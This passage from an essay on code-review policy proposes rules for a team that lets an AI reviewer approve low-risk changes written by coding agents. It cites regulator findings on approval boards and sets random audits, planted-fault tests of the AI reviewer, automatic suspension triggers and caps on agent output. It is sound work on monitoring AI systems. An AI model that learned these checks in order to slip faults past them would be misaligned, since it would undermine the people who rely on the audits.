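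The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found similar weaknesses at financial firms, where failed technology changes accounted for about a quarter of high-severity incidents. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021) reports that firms' change-approval boards approved over 90% of the major changes the regulator examined from 2019, and that some boards had never rejected one. Major changes were twice as likely as standard ones to cause an incident. The approval rate alone doesn't prove that the boards were careless, because teams may have fixed or withdrawn their worst proposals before the meeting. Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* explains that the FCA suggested the boards might be acting as "flight control", coordinating changes instead of judging whether they were safe.

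Requiring a senior engineer to sign off on every change also adds a second queue. For a team that merges 400 changes a week, even five minutes each adds up to more than 33 hours. That is nearly a full-time job, and five minutes is hardly enough to understand most changes. If only the 20 most dangerous changes need sign-off, the engineer can spend half an hour on each and finish in ten hours. Amazon's 90-day reset was closer to this model, since it covered only the most important retail systems.

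DORA (2019) recommended replacing heavy outside approval with review by colleagues during development, backed by automated checks. Its findings don't support dropping human review altogether, and companies that replace those colleagues with AI are going beyond what the research tested.

### A policy for 400 changes a week

The following policy is for an imaginary team of 14 reviewers who each have five hours a week for review. At 400 lines an hour, together they can read 28,000 lines a week. The team has 400 changes a week, averaging 100 lines each, and about half are low-risk.

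| Question | Rule |
|---|---|
| What is exempt? | Changes of up to 175 lines that a classifier labels low-risk and an AI reviewer approves, or about 200 a week |
| What always needs a person before merging? | Payments, logins and permissions, deletion or migration of data, audit logs, the release and rollback systems, agents' instructions, and this policy |
| Who owns the exemption? | One named engineer |
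| Who may widen it? | The owner proposes, and the head of reliability approves |
| Who may suspend it? | Anyone on the team |
| How many changes does the team audit? | 25 exempted changes a week, chosen at random by software |
| How many faults does it plant? | Two a week for human reviewers and 20 a month for the AI reviewer |
| When does it expire? | After 13 weeks, unless the head of reliability renews it |
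| What suspends it automatically? | Any one of the five conditions below |

Software suspends the exemption if:

- an exempted change exposes or destroys customer data, or causes a serious outage
- engineers revert seven exempted changes in a four-week period
- auditors decide that four of the period's 100 audited changes should have gone to a person
- the AI reviewer catches fewer than 16 of the month's 20 planted faults
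- the previous week's audits are unfinished.

The limits balance false alarms against missed problems. The audit rule will suspend the exemption about 2% of the time if 1% of exempted changes are mislabeled, and about 74% of the time if 5% are. An AI reviewer whose true catch rate for such faults is 90% has a 4% chance of failing the monthly test, while one whose true rate is 70% has a 76% chance.

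Before the exemption starts, people review every change for eight weeks while the classifier only adds labels. At 200 low-risk changes a week, this provides a baseline of 1,600 changes. The baseline is rough, since six reverts in 1,600 would be compatible with a true revert rate between 0.14% and 0.82%. The team should still put the limit of seven in writing and revise it only if the head of reliability agrees.

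In the 13 weeks before each expiry date, the team audits 325 changes, just above the 299 it needs for a 95% chance of finding a problem that affects 1 in 100. It can therefore say something definite about common faults at each renewal. It will know very little about faults that affect 1 in 1,000, so the policy excludes the most dangerous kinds of change whatever the classifier predicts.

To widen the exemption, the owner has to show results for the changes that the new rule would add to it. Meta did not report such results when it raised its risk limit. People keep reviewing these changes until they have seen 299 in a row that they would not have stopped. If they find one that they would have stopped, they have to review 473 in total without finding a second. At 40 changes a week, this takes about eight weeks if they find none and 12 if they find one.

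If the team replaces the AI reviewer, the old one keeps making the decisions until the new one passes the planted-fault test. If the team replaces the coding agent, it doubles the audits to 50 a week for six weeks, for a total of 300 audits of the new agent's work.

In a normal week, people read about 20,000 lines of non-exempt changes, 2,500 lines of audits and 200 lines of planted faults, which is 81% of what they can read. Doubling the audits raises this to about 90% and, by the simple queue formula, roughly doubles the delay. A team that changed coding agents every two months would have doubled audits and longer delays most of the time, so it might choose to skip some upgrades.

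Suspending the exemption is the hardest part of the policy to sustain. If the 200 exempted changes go back to the human queue, reviewers would have 40,000 lines to read and time for only 28,000. The backlog would grow every day, and within a week or two someone would propose lifting the suspension early or approving changes without reading them. The policy therefore also has to limit the agents to about 225 changes a week during a suspension, which keeps reviewers at roughly 80% of capacity. Management has to accept that loss of output when it approves the exemption, because it will be much harder to accept under deadline pressure.
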